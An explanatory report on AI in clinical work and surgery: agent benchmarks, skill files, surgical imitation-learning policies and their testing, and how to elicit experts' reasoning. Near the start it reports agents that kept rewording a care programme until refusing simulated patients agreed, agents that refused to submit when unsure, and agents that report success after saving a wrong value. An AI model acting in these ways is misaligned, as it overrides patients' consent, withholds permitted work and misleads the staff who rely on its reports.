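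Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and agent software, with three attempts at each task. The best combination completed 28.0% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 18.7% on all three. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. The study also lacked a strong human baseline, so these figures don't show how far the agents fell short of trained staff.

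The largest group of failures, 35.4%, involved errors of medical or procedural judgement. The agent often had the relevant evidence but still reached the wrong conclusion. It skipped a required step in 18.7% of failures and misread the wording of a rule in 13.2%. In another 337 failures, the agent kept changing how it described a care programme until a simulated patient who had first refused said yes. An agent could complete its workflow this way without obtaining meaningful consent.

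The handbook helped with some tasks. When the researchers removed its workflow instructions, one agent's success rate in reviewing requests on the insurer's behalf fell from 32.0% to 17.3%. For requests to insurers, however, the agent did slightly better with no handbook than with either part alone. With only one part, it checked exhaustively and often refused to submit when it was unsure. More text can therefore make an agent more hesitant without making it more accurate.

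How well a skill file works depends on the agent using it as well as on the text. In *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5 fully completed 48% of the 64 tasks with files it had drafted itself, while a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, fully completed 14% with the same files. A clinic should therefore approve a skill file for a particular agent and repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model.

### Reviewing and maintaining a skill file

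A pharmacist can read the warfarin file in a few minutes, checking whether each line is true and when it doesn't apply. Skills can also contain program code, which many clinicians cannot assess, so a clinic should exclude code or have a programmer review it.

The short description at the top of the file needs the same care, because Claude uses it to decide when to apply the skill. A description such as "adjusts blood-thinner doses" could lead Claude to use the warfarin rule for a patient taking a different drug. Anthropic recommends testing a skill with several requests that should activate it, and a clinic should also test some requests that should not activate it.

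The next step is to run the agent on cases that differ from the recording in one important respect:

| Altered case | Correct action |
|---|---|
| INR 3.6, no new antibiotic | Reduce the weekly dose by 10% |
| INR 3.6, antibiotic started three days ago | Leave the dose alone and contact the pharmacist |
| INR 9 | Contact the pharmacist immediately |
| Medication list will not open | Leave the dose alone and contact the pharmacist |
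| Patient takes a different blood thinner | Do not use this skill |

The clinic should run each case several times, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. It should also compare the patient record before and after each run, as Reintjes and colleagues did, because an agent can report success after saving the wrong number.

Every change to the skill file needs a date, an author and a reason. Suppose a temporary pharmacist records how she adjusts warfarin doses, and Claude proposes an update that drops the check for antibiotics. If she accepts the update without reading it, a version history lets a colleague find the deletion and restore the line. If a patient later bleeds, the clinic can also check which instructions the agent had that day.

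The file should have a named owner, who reviews it when clinical guidance, the record system or the AI model changes. In the warfarin clinic, the owner could be the senior pharmacist, with authority to withdraw the skill immediately. Without an owner, each colleague may assume someone else has checked it.

Even a careful owner may miss a check that nobody wrote down. A second pharmacist from the same clinic may be so used to the antibiotic check that she doesn't notice it's missing. A capable model might make the check without instructions, because it has learned elsewhere that antibiotics can interact with warfarin. The altered case would then pass, and the gap in the file would stay hidden until the clinic switched to a model that followed the text more literally.

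## Surgical policies learned from motion: training, testing and correction

Engineers have to judge a surgical policy by measuring what it does, whereas a pharmacist can question a skill file line by line. One measure is *offline error*, how far the policy's predicted actions differ from the expert's on stored recordings. Another method is a *closed-loop test*, in which the policy acts and must deal with the results of its own actions. Offline error is much cheaper to measure because it needs no robot, simulator or animal, but it can be a poor guide to safety.

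### How small errors build up

Researchers call each situation in a demonstration a *state*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the usual training goal in roughly this form:

choose π to minimise E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*)

Here π is the policy, π* is the expert, and ℓ(s, π) is a penalty for acting differently from the expert in state s. E means the average, and d(π*) is the mix of states that arise when the expert is in control. But once the policy controls the working robot, the states come from d(π).

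Suppose a robot stops two millimetres short of a needle. The camera now shows the gripper in a position that never occurred in the surgeon's recordings, so the policy has no close example to follow. The robot's next movement is likely to be worse, which takes it further from anything the surgeon demonstrated.

Ross and colleagues give a limit on the damage. Let T be the number of steps in the task, and let ε be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from the expert's own work. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost J satisfies

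J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

In the worst case, the extra error therefore grows with the square of the task's length, and some tasks do behave this way.

A policy that makes five decisions a second for one minute has a T of 300. Suppose it disagrees with the expert once in 1,000 expert states. If it recovered from each mistake immediately, it would make 0.3 mistakes per run on average. If it never recovered from its first mistake, it would spend an average of about 41 steps in error. The formula's upper limit is 90. For a two-minute task, the limit rises fourfold, to 360.

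The growth is slower if the expert also labels the states that the policy itself reaches. Let ε now be the rate of disagreement in those states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

With the same T and ε, the extra cost is at most 0.3 if u is 1, and 1.5 if u is 5. The extra cost grows in proportion to εT as long as u stays small, which requires mistakes that an expert can quickly correct, such as closing a gripper before it reaches its target. For irreversible mistakes, such as cutting a bile duct, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

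Ross and colleagues collect these labels with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations, run it, and record the states it reaches. The expert then says what she would have done in each state. Developers add her answers to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat. The guarantee for DAgger assumes many rounds and a mathematically well-behaved penalty, conditions that large neural networks generally don't meet. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario, where crashes hurt no one. In surgery, developers have to let an unfinished policy make its mistakes in simulators, on artificial organs or on animal tissue.

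Both formulas let engineers choose how much each mistake counts, but the training penalty usually doesn't reflect that choice. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near a cliff, where DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert driver as equally bad. Similarly, a clip placed slightly too high and a clip placed on the wrong tube could each count as one error.

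### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder's tubes

The best-known surgical policy trained by imitation is the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy, which Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *SRT-H*. It performs one part of gallbladder removal, on pig organs outside the body. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same to the second tube. The first is usually the duct that carries bile and the second the artery. The procedure has 17 steps, counting the return to a resting position after every clip and cut.

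*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system with two levels. Every three seconds, a planner examines the five most recent endoscope images. It produces the next task in words, such as "place second clip on left tube", a correction, such as "move right arm to the right", and a flag that indicates whether a correction is needed. The flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the lower-level policy. That policy combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and the robot's wrist cameras to generate about two seconds of movement.

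*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a training collection of more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, about 20 hours in all, though *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives the training set as roughly 16,000 sequences. Two research assistants without clinical jobs performed the demonstrations after a surgical resident trained them. The "expert" in the formulas above was therefore a skilled laboratory operator, and the policy could not have learned a surgeon's judgement from these recordings.

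To get many demonstrations from each organ, the assistants used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. They made a real cut only in the last repetition, so software added the closing movement to most of the cutting demonstrations afterwards. The team also excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct, although a surgeon operating on a patient can't exclude such cases.

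Some of the recordings address compounding error. The assistants deliberately put the instruments in bad positions, for example after a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. These demonstrations give the policy examples outside the ordinary course of the task. But the assistants had to think of the failures themselves, whereas DAgger collects the failures the policy produces.

Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders not used in its training, and it completed the task on all eight. This is too small a sample to reveal an uncommon failure. People still loaded the clips and changed the instruments, as a nurse would. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved less and its movements were smoother, but it took nearly 41% longer. It also coped when the team added red dye to imitate blood, though the organs did not bleed or move with breathing.

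Videos of these operations on the *SRT-H* project page show the gripper missing the gallbladder and the clip applier closing in on both tubes at once. In each case the planner issued a correction and the robot tried again.

A person can give the same kind of correction aloud. The Robot Report gives the example "move the left arm a bit to the left" and adds that the robot learns from such feedback. A spoken correction first replaces the instruction that the lower-level policy receives, which changes the movement at once but leaves the weights unchanged. The developers can later retrain the planner on such corrections so that it generates the right instruction itself. The project page calls this step "HL Dagger", meaning DAgger for the high-level planner.

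This makes some faults much easier to correct than others. If the planner misses the moment to move left, someone can correct it with a few words. But retraining the planner won't fix a lower-level policy that moves left by the wrong amount, so someone has to go back to the controls and demonstrate the movement.

### Removing the appendix from live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, published in September 2026, researchers in Seoul applied imitation learning in living animals. They collected the demonstrations without the robot, by attaching a small sensor unit to the shaft of each of the surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments. The unit recorded how the instrument turned and tilted, how deep it went and how far its jaws were open.

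The surgeon made 1,003 recordings on four live rabbits in one session. The team discarded 154, mostly because of poor sensor data, and trained the policy on the remaining 849, which total 135 minutes. The surgeon rehearsed the cut repeatedly without electric current but divided each animal's appendix only once, in a final recording, so the policy had at most four real examples of the most dangerous step.

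The policy also could not determine how far the operation had progressed, because its input covered only the last 0.2 seconds. Separate software was supposed to identify the current phase from the video: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cutting site, or cutting. With the endoscope used on the test animals, its output matched the surgeon's choice on 24.6% of control steps, about the same as random guessing among four phases. So the surgeon chose each phase by pressing a key.

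The team then tried the robot on four other live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their positions and handed over control, but could take it back at any moment. In three rabbits, the policy went from the first approach to the final cut in 34, 17 and 15 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the left arm started in an awkward position, and safety software stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

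The policy succeeded all three times it acted, but these were all on one day, and a surgeon decided the sequence. The study shows that a policy can reproduce a surgeon's movements in living tissue, but it gives no evidence that the policy can determine when to cut.

### Why low error on recordings cannot certify a policy

Before the live operations, the Seoul team compared 31 designs in a simulated abdomen, running each 16 times for 15 seconds. The main safety measure was the *trocar violation*. A trocar is the tube through which an instrument enters the body, and the instrument should pivot around the entry point. The team counted a violation when the shaft moved more than 10 millimetres from that point, for instance because the policy was pushing the instrument hard against tissue.

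Every design in this table used the same general-purpose vision model to interpret the camera images. The team varied how many of the model's final blocks (groups of layers) they retrained on the surgical recordings.

| Blocks retrained | Offline error | Trocar violations | Reached the site and closed on tissue without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
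| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

Offline error fell with every extra block, but violations rose from 1 of 16 runs to 11 of 16. A developer who chose the policy with the lowest offline error would have picked the most dangerous one in the table. With so few runs, the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the difference between the first and last rows is unlikely to be.

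One plausible explanation is that retraining more of the vision model fitted it to details specific to the recordings and weakened general abilities that would have helped in unfamiliar positions. The closer fit would lower offline error, which is measured only in states that the surgeon reached. The study doesn't establish the cause, but three further results show other ways in which offline error can be misleading.

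A policy can reproduce errors in the recordings it learns from. In the early version of the sensor unit, the depth signal lagged the tilt signal by about a third of a second. When the team trained the policy without correcting for this lag, its offline error fell from 0.148 to 0.138, but the share of runs with a successful, violation-free lift also fell, from 81% to 19%. The recordings used to measure offline error contained the same lag, so the policy was matching faulty data.

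The same weights can also behave differently under different settings. The chosen policy normally carried out three actions from each plan before replanning. When the team made it replan after every action, violations rose from 19% to 69%. Its offline error remained 0.148 because the weights had not changed.

A policy can predict the recordings well for the wrong reason. The team left the current jaw opening out of the policy's input because a policy given this information learned that closed jaws should keep closing. That prediction is usually right in stored recordings, but on a live robot it could make one premature closure continue by itself, much like the driving policy that brakes because its brake light is on.

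A large offline error can still be a warning. The design with the highest error in the comparison, 0.184, never completed the approach to the cutting site. Low error is less informative because it shows only that the policy resembles the surgeon on average, in situations the surgeon created. A few seconds of dangerous movement barely affect an average taken over hours of recordings.

Developers can improve tests on recordings by checking the events that matter. For the live-animal policy, the team set error limits in advance and tested the policy on recordings held back from training. The policy wrongly switched on the current 1.9% of the time, against a limit of 5%, and failed to switch it on 3.2% of the time, against a limit of 30%. The stricter limit on wrong activation makes sense because burning the wrong tissue is worse than waiting. But this test can't show what happens after the policy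 makes its own mistake.

Closed-loop tests have weaknesses too. A policy that does nothing causes no violations, so the team chose its design by how often it completed the approach safely. The simulator also overestimated violations. The chosen design had violations in 19% of simulated runs but none in about 18 minutes of real-robot tests on a dead rabbit, and none in the live animals. On another task the simulator could just as easily underestimate violations, so it can help to choose among designs but can't replace tests on the real robot.

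### Learning from published surgical video

Sensor units and robot consoles supply accurate motion data, but far more surgical video exists without such data. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this video could help train a robot. For each frame, software estimates the instrument's position by adjusting a computer model of the instrument until its rendered image matches the video. The change in position between frames serves as the recorded action.

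These estimates were off by an average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle holder and 9.5 for scissors, compared with about 1.4 millimetres of depth error for the Seoul sensor units. Some of this error probably cancels out, because an instrument that always appears six millimetres too deep still appears to move in the right direction. The researchers also combined the video with accurate recordings from artificial tissue and gave the video half as much weight in training.

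Three types of model were trained to pick up a needle and to cut a clipped tube during gallbladder removal. ACT was trained from scratch, while π0 had been pretrained on general robot data and Gr00t-H on medical robot data. The table gives the successes out of 20 attempts at the cutting task.

| Model | Training data | Artificial gallbladder | Normal tissue | Abnormal tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
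| ACT | Artificial only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| ACT | Artificial plus video | 17 | 14 | 10 |
| π0 | Artificial only | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| π0 | Artificial plus video | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| Gr00t-H | Artificial only | 16 | 4 | 5 |
| Gr00t-H | Artificial plus video | 14 | 11 | 10 |

In the "abnormal" tissue, the duct and artery were swapped or still partly covered. Even with video, no model succeeded on this tissue more than half the time. Surgeons meet such variations in patients, but the team that recorded the *ImitateCholec* demonstrations excluded organs with similar problems.

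In the needle task, the models benefited from the video's estimated movements as well as its more varied pictures. When the researchers doubled the number of recordings on artificial tissue and added no video, ACT did slightly better on the artificial pad but failed all 20 attempts on pig liver and gallbladder. Adding the video but labelling every instrument as motionless raised average success on real tissue by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 when the estimated movements were included.

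The video for the cutting task came from *ImitateCholec*, so it shows laboratory work on pig organs with the same kind of robot. The researchers replaced the measured motion in that collection with estimates. The experiment is good evidence that video with estimated movements can improve a policy that also learns from accurate recordings, but weaker evidence that video of ordinary operations would help it learn to cut.

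Consent differs between the video sources, and Chen and colleagues do not discuss it. *ImitateCholec* involved no patients, and the two operators knew they were recording demonstrations for a robot. The robot manufacturer Intuitive Surgical recorded much of the needle video at its training sessions. *Intuitive Surgical SurgToolLoc and SurgVU Challenges Results* (2023) reports that trainees and some experts worked on anaesthetised pigs or pig organs. *Surgical Visual Understanding (SurgVU) Dataset* (Zia, Berniker and colleagues, 2025) describes 155 sessions and more than 840 hours of video but does not mention the surgeons' consent. An earlier study of similar exercises, *Temporal clustering of surgical activities in robot-assisted surgery*, reports that every surgeon gave informed consent.

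The remaining needle video shows operations on people with prostate cancer. Psychogyios, Colleoni and colleagues (2024) released it as *SAR-RARP50 train set*. Its licence allows non-commercial reuse but does not establish whether the patients agreed to publication or to robot training. SARAS addresses part of this question for its *Challenge Dataset*, also of prostate operations, by reporting that patients consented to both the recording and its distribution.

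### What people can inspect inside a policy

The instructions are the easiest part of SRT-H to inspect. A supervisor who reads "place second clip on left tube" while the clip applier approaches the right tube has a reason to stop the robot. The instruction also directly affects the movement, because the lower-level policy receives it as an input. Engineers can test this by changing the instruction while keeping the images the same. If the robot still moves the same way, the instructions are a poor guide to its behaviour.

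The planner was 97% accurate at choosing the next step and 95% accurate at judging whether a correction was needed, but only 70% accurate at choosing among 18 kinds of correction. The robot still completed all eight operations, so a wrong instruction doesn't reliably predict a failed operation, perhaps because the planner can choose again three seconds later. Even when the instruction is correct, the lower-level policy may clip the correct tube in the wrong place. The instruction also doesn't include a reason for the choice of tube.

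*Attention* scores are another source of evidence. They show how much weight a network gives to different parts of its input. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* (van Amsterdam, Funke and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that recognises surgical gestures from video and instrument motion. Its scores indicated which of the two it was relying on at each moment. Such scores could help an engineer find a policy that relies on video even when smoke blocks the view. But this network only labels gestures and doesn't control a robot, so the study can't show whether unusual attention scores precede surgical errors. A high score for the correct part of an image also doesn't prove that the policy interpreted that part correctly.

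Engineers can also look for *internal features*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as contact with tissue. They often train a small second program to detect these patterns. The phase software in the rabbit study worked in a similar way, using features from a vision model to estimate how far the operation had progressed. It learned from recordings and then failed with a different endoscope. A warning system built on internal features could also fail on unfamiliar images, when the policy itself is less reliable.

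*Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, still lists the interpretability of learned systems as a challenge. One alternative is to build the system from parts that people can check separately. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that controls the surgeon's camera view. One part identifies the instruments, tissue and stage of the operation, and another selects an action by transparent rules. If the view is wrong, an engineer can find out whether the robot misidentified the scene or applied a bad rule. The robot controlled the camera through whole operations on soft tissue in living subjects. However, rules for how hard to pull on an inflamed gallbladder are harder to write than rules for where to point a camera.

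There is still little evidence that any of these methods can predict a surgical robot's failures. A direct test would be to show inspectors the instructions, attention scores or internal features from a set of new runs and ask them, before they learn the results, to predict which runs will fail. The extra information would add little to supervision unless their predictions were better than those of a surgeon who watched only the ordinary video.

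### Ways to correct a policy

To correct a policy, people can stop or redirect it, restrict what the robot may do, or change the data and train it again.

| Correction | What it changes | What it can leave wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations | The examples available for the next round of training | Faults caused by a missing camera view or a poor sensor |
| Live intervention | The movement in progress | The same mistake next time, unless developers retrain |
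| Hard limits outside the policy | The movements that the robot may carry out | An ordinary-looking movement on the wrong tissue |
| Retraining | The weights | Abilities that worked before |

New demonstrations help most when the existing ones lack the situation that caused the failure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, trained robots to take hold of the loose thread while a surgeon stitches. One type of policy failed to make a coherent attempt in 25–30% of tests when trained on 32 to 64 demonstrations, but in none when trained on all 160. All four types of policy still misjudged the distance to the thread in 20–35% of tests, and extra demonstrations did little to help. Removing the side camera made distance errors more common, so a better view of depth might help more than additional demonstrations.

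New demonstrations should also come from the conditions in which the robot will work. The Seoul team trained its live-animal policy with and without 533 earlier recordings from dead rabbits, and both versions passed the same checks. The earlier recordings clearly reduced offline error only when the team used a quarter of the live-animal data.

Live intervention can prevent harm if the supervisor notices the problem in time. In the three completed rabbit operations, the policy applied electric current for a total of 3.0 to 4.6 seconds. A surgeon who saw the jaws close on the wrong tissue would have had very little time to react. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes systems that shift control between surgeon and robot based on the system's level of uncertainty. This could give the surgeon more warning if that uncertainty is high when the system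 is about to make a mistake.

Working with a person can also make an imperfect policy more useful. On its own, the best of Wang and colleagues' policies grasped the thread in 75% of tests. In a live trial with a surgeon, who handed it the thread after each stitch, it completed 92% of stitches. The two tests measured different things, so the gap isn't the exact benefit of having a surgeon present. If the robot drops a thread, the surgeon can offer it again, which makes this task much safer to share than cutting.

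Hard limits work even when nobody understands why the policy chose an action. In the rabbit study, the robot could apply current only if the policy's signal was strong enough, the policy had output the command twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and the operator's safety switch allowed it. Other software would stop the robot if an instrument strayed more than five millimetres from its entry point. The largest deviation under the policy's control was 0.84 millimetres, and instruments exceeded the limit that day only when people were steering the robot by hand.

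These limits depend on quantities a sensor can measure. Closed jaws may be holding the appendix or a loop of healthy bowel, and the robot would pass all five checks either way. Engineers could add a limit based on software that recognises tissue, but that software would also be a trained model and could fail with a new endoscope. Stopping isn't always safe either. The robot arm that halted in the fourth rabbit had not yet touched tissue, but stopping halfway through cutting an artery would leave the surgeon with an emergency.

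Retraining is the only one of these corrections that changes what the policy has learned, and it can damage existing abilities. Engineers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. DAgger reduces the risk by training on all the earlier data along with the new, which is another reason to keep demonstrations in a restricted archive after training. Some risk remains, however. In *SurgVIL*, adding video raised Gr00t-H's successes at cutting normal tissue from 4 to 11, while its successes on the artificial gallbladder fell from 16 to 14.

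With 20 attempts per version, two fewer successes could easily be chance. A team would need about 140 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the success rate from 95% to 85%, at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible in a simulator but expensive on animal tissue, so the team could run the large comparison in simulation and save the tissue for the steps where a mistake would do the most harm.

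Developers should test each retrained version on everything the previous version passed, as well as on the case that prompted the correction. The tests should use the same endoscope, instruments and control settings as the operating room, because the Seoul policy became much more dangerous when only its planning interval changed. If a hospital buys a new endoscope, it should repeat the tests even though the policy's weights have not changed.

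## What experts leave out when they explain their decisions

Sensors can record how far a surgeon moved an instrument, but not why she moved it. Developers depend on her to explain why, and she can only report the thinking that she noticed and can put into words. When researchers studied what a few expert surgeons said while teaching a procedure, they found that the surgeons had left out more than half of the decisions it required.

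### Why practice makes a skill hard to describe

A trainee learning colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, follows rules she can recite, such as pulling back when the view disappears. Psychologists call this *declarative knowledge*. With years of practice it becomes *procedural knowledge*, or knowing how to do the task. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, explain that a practised skill runs much faster than conscious thought and largely outside awareness. The expert can no longer consciously recall many of the separate steps, so she skips them when she describes the task.

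An expert may also fill gaps in her explanation without realising it. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* warns that clinicians who teach recall only about 30% of the decisions they make automatically and may fill in the rest from faulty assumptions.

Doctors outside surgery report a similar difficulty. In *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked 39 physicians how hard they found it to put their reasoning into words and how much they relied on intuition. The combined score averaged 3.54 out of 5. Respondents also said their notes usually record their conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. In a separate interview, a senior lung specialist described worrying about patients before being able to say why. Doctors can't report reasoning they don't notice, so these answers may understate the problem.

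### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

A pathologist who thinks aloud says whatever she is thinking as she works, such as "Dark cells at the edge. Closer. No, just lymphocytes." If a colleague asks her an hour later why she zoomed in, she might answer that cancer often enters a lymph node at its edge. That explanation is useful for teaching, but she may not have thought of it when she zoomed in.

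Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's explanations of their own decisions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they praised the quality of the stockings. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it had influenced them, nearly all denied it.

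Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as they would a stranger's, by working out what would plausibly cause it. In several experiments, participants' explanations resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. They accepted that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, but doubted people's reports of what caused a judgement.

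K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the value of a report depends on what the person was attending to and when the researcher asks. People can voice a thought while they are having it, and can recover some of it shortly afterwards. If the question comes much later, or concerns something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. In many of the experiments Nisbett and Wilson relied on, researchers asked such questions. The stocking study has a further weakness, because each shopper made only one choice and couldn't see a pattern that appears only across many shoppers.

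Ericsson and Simon also held that voicing thoughts may slow people down but shouldn't change how they think, whereas explaining each step adds new thinking. A later analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011), supported this, finding that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while instructions to explain tended to improve it. An expert who explains her steps to a recorder may therefore perform the task somewhat better than she normally does.

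Both sides of this dispute would distrust an answer to "why did you do that?" given long after the event, and Ericsson and Simon accept that a person may notice only the result of a step that has become automatic. Thinking aloud can therefore give a more reliable record of what the expert was attending to than a later explanation can, but it can't recover what she did without noticing.

### What surgeons omit when they teach

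Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior trainee, who only watched. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked the surgeons to think aloud and to describe every step and decision as thoroughly as possible, which in Ericsson and Simon's terms was closer to explaining than to thinking aloud.

Afterwards, an interviewer reviewed the films and asked each surgeon about the decisions behind the actions, a method called *cognitive task analysis*. The team used these interviews to draw up a checklist of 26 steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard to push without causing harm and whether the patient was tolerating the procedure. They then counted how many of the steps and how many of the decisions each surgeon had covered while teaching.

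| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decision points described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The paper gives the number of decision points as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The figures for surgeons B and C fit only a total of 16, so the three surgeons probably described seven, four and six of the 16 points.

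Some omissions may have been harmless. A surgeon has no reason to discuss how to remove a polyp if the patient has none. But the list came from the same three surgeons, so it can't include any decision that all three also left out of the interviews. One person conducted all the interviews, and a second interviewer might have produced a different list.

Recording several experts should fill some of the gaps. If the three surgeons' omissions were independent, the chance that all of them left out a given decision would be 0.57 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 27%, so together they would describe about 73% of decisions. But surgeons with similar training probably forget similar things. If B and C mentioned only decisions that A also mentioned, the three together would still describe only 43%.

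The truth probably lies between these figures. Suppose each expert has a 60% chance of mentioning each decision in one half of the list and a 10% chance for each decision in the other half. Three experts would then cover about 60% of the list, and ten about 83%. Each additional expert adds less, because the remaining decisions are those almost everyone makes without noticing.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Three experts taught the operation on film and then gave structured interviews. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons to build a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions. They explained how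 to perform an action only 13% of the time.

At the start of the interviews, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 steps (44%) without prompting. Structured questions raised the average to 31 (66%), which still left 15 steps unmentioned. A sample of three teachers and five decisions can't establish a general rate of omission, but the result agrees with the colonoscopy study.

Teaching the recovered steps seems to help human learners. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 students and trainees to ordinary teaching of cricothyrotomy or to teaching built from interviews with six surgeons. On a plastic model, the group taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 out of 19, against 15.14 for the other group. But the scoring checklist came from the same interviews,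 and the higher-scoring group had practised with a guide made from that checklist. Part of the difference may be only because they had been taught what the examiners were looking for.

### Pathology-CoT and the reasons an AI wrote

A developer can avoid long interviews by having an AI system write the reasons for experts' decisions and asking the experts only to check them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pathology-CoT* for pathologists searching lymph nodes for colorectal cancer. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, a written series of reasoning steps.

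Eight pathologists at Stanford examined 137 slides from 25 cases while software logged their movements. Four were senior specialists and four were still in training (two fellows and two residents). The logs covered 10.6 hours of viewing. The software counted a view as a deliberate inspection if the pathologist held still for more than one second or moved steadily across an area for more than two. It removed views of nearly the whole slide and merged overlapping ones.

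For each remaining region, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro received the task, pictures of the region and, when available, part of the pathologist's spoken commentary. It drafted an explanation of why an expert would look there and what the region showed. Two other pathologists then accepted, edited or rejected the drafts. The finished dataset has 5,222 rounds, each containing either a decision to zoom in or a description of the findings.

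In this dataset, the recorded pathologists chose where to look, Gemini generated reasons for those choices, and reviewers judged whether the reasons were acceptable. If a resident zoomed in because he had lost his place, Gemini could attribute the zoom to suspicious cells at the edge of the node. A reviewer could approve that explanation as good pathology without knowing whether it had anything to do with the resident's decision.

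Wang and colleagues contrast their dataset with one derived from an AI model by writing that "the thinking ability is based on expert pathologists". The study's design supports this claim for the choice of regions, but much more weakly for the reasons, except where Gemini had the pathologist's own commentary. Wang and colleagues don't report how many cases included that commentary.

The paper reports that reviewers left over 80% of the AI text unedited. This figure comes from a timing test on 78 rounds, not the whole dataset. One reviewer revised 15.6% of the drafts and the other revised 21.7%, so only the first left more than 80% unedited.

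The reviewers also worked quickly, averaging 12.1 and 9.7 seconds per round when they accepted a draft unchanged. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read 40 to 50 words, but the descriptions averaged 152 words for a broad view and 82 for a close-up. Even if each description was spread over two rounds, the reviewers can seldom have read a long one in full and also studied the image.

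Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's draft could subtly influence the reviewer's final version (*anchoring*). They could measure this by asking the recorded pathologists for their own reasons before showing them the drafts. They could also give reviewers convincing explanations for regions that no pathologist had chosen to inspect. If the reviewers accepted about 80% of those too, their approval would be weak evidence of why the recorded pathologists looked where they did.

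A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in July 2026, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Zhi Huang, PhD*. Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists may be better* reports that the team compared the logged regions with eye-tracking data. This comparison helps confirm where the pathologists looked, but not why they looked there. In *PathStream*, by contrast, the findings come from the person who examined the slide, so they are more clearly that person's own view.

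### Three scores that cannot all be right

Wang and colleagues used the recordings to build a system called Pathologist-o3. A small program, trained on 1,521 regions from the logs, proposes regions to examine, and Gemini describes them and gives a verdict on the slide. The training did not use the approved reasons, so the system's results are evidence about the value of knowing where experts look. Changing the order in which the system received the experts' regions made little difference, which also suggests that it did not depend on following their train of thought.

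The paper reports that, in its main test, the system found every positive case (100% recall). It also reports that 84.5% of the system's positive verdicts were correct (precision), as were 75.4% of all its verdicts (accuracy).

These figures can't all describe the same set of yes-or-no verdicts. Let TP be the number of cancerous slides the system found, FP the number of false alarms, and TN the number of healthy slides it correctly cleared. With a recall of 100% there are no missed cancers, so

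precision = TP / (TP + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP)

The second fraction adds TN to both the top and the bottom of the first, which cannot lower it. Accuracy must therefore be at least 84.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to an imbalance between positive and negative cases, but this minimum holds for any mix of the two.

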